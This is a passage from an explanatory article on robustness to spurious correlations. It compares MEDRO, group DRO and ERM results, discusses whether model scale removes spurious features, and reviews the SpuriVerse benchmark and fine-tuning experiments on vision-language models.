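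$$\sum_{i} R_{i,i} + \gamma\,\max_{i,j} R_{i,j}$$

The sum rewards each expert for doing well in its own environment, and the maximum penalises the worst pairing of expert and environment. The environment of a test input is unknown, so MEDRO either averages the experts' outputs or uses a small gating network to weight them according to the input.

Average worst-group accuracy over eight datasets was 57.6% for ERM, 67.4% for group DRO, 69.5% for MEDRO with averaging and 70.0% for MEDRO with gating. LISA, which trains on blends of examples, reached 69.3%. Group DRO with several final layers scored 67.8%, so the extra layers alone explain little of MEDRO's gain over group DRO.

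The results of Jeong and colleagues do not establish that using a single classifier is the problem. If the experts are linear, averaging their outputs gives the same predictions as one linear layer with averaged weights. MEDRO therefore keeps most of its gain over group DRO with a single final classifier at test time, and gating adds only half a point. A gated network is also one function of the input, so the definition of an optimally robust classifier already allows it. The results are better evidence for a different way of training than against minimising worst-case risk.

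### Does scale make the objective unnecessary?

Large models train on data from far more environments than any benchmark contains. According to the scaling view, ERM on enough varied data will produce a model that doesn't rely on spurious features. The argument is that the data will include some cows on beaches, so a model that fits all of it well will have to recognise the cows themselves.

The opposing argument concerns *causal confusion*, where a model gets causes wrong because it has learned from correlations. More data from the same mix of environments doesn't change those correlations. In the two-cue problem, ERM still follows colour if 85% of the training data have $p$ = 0.9 and 15% have $p$ = 0.1, and it would learn the same rule from a thousand times as many examples.

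The example leaves out two advantages of large models. First, they can often infer the environment from the input. If a photograph's style shows where it came from, a flexible model can learn to reverse the colour rule in the environments where it is reversed, and its error falls to 10% in every environment. Second, a larger model may extract better stable features. If shape became right 95% of the time, ERM would follow shape on the same data. The problem remains when a model cannot infer the environment from the input and the stable features leave the label uncertain, as in predicting which patients will die.

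Acting on predictions can also change the correlations behind them. If a hospital starts treating patients with high risk scores earlier, the signs that produced those scores will predict death less well. Regular retraining can keep up with gradual changes, but sudden ones cause harm before the new data arrive. It therefore matters a lot whether fine-tuning can remove the spurious correlations a model learned in pretraining.

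#### Vision-language models on SpuriVerse

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for such correlations in models that answer questions about images. They built their benchmark in five steps:

1. Collect the 11,225 questions that the model GPT-4o got wrong, out of 55,911 from existing benchmarks.
2. Ask GPT-4o which errors a spurious feature might explain, and have people check its answers. This left 194 questions.
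3. Write two descriptions of a scene for each question, one with the spurious feature and one without it, such that the correct answer is the same for both.
4. Generate ten images from each description.
5. Keep the questions on which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

The result is 124 questions, each with its original image and ten artificial ones that contain the misleading feature. In one, a person is walking with ski poles, and models answer that the person is skiing.

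All 15 models scored below random guessing (40.7%) on the original images, and the best two reached 37.9%. The best score on the artificial images was 51.5%, but the models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

Training on large datasets had clearly not removed every spurious correlation from these models. But the low scores are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs, because Yang and colleagues selected the questions from GPT-4o's mistakes. The 124 questions are about 0.2% of those they started with, although their filter probably missed other cases. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the scores do not describe current systems.

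Telling GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on some of the original images raised accuracy on held-out correlations from 35.2% to 45.6%, and training on the artificial images raised it to 78.4%.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as a general skill of avoiding shortcuts. However, the held-out set contains only about 25 questions, and the most obvious answer is wrong in every question of this kind, so the model could have learned simply to distrust obvious answers. That would also fit the 14% drop in overall performance that they report. On their interpretation, the drop shows how much the model's ordinary performance depends on shortcuts, and Nastl and Hardt found the same kind of loss from discarding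 features.

Relying on scale makes most sense for general-purpose services that handle everyday photographs or text, where the input almost determines the answer and the training data contain many similar cases. The argument for worst-case training is much stronger for a narrow task such as predicting deaths from hospital records, because the labels stay uncertain however large the model is, and a new hospital may record or treat its patients in a way that no training hospital did. But the developer still has to specify which of those practices might change.
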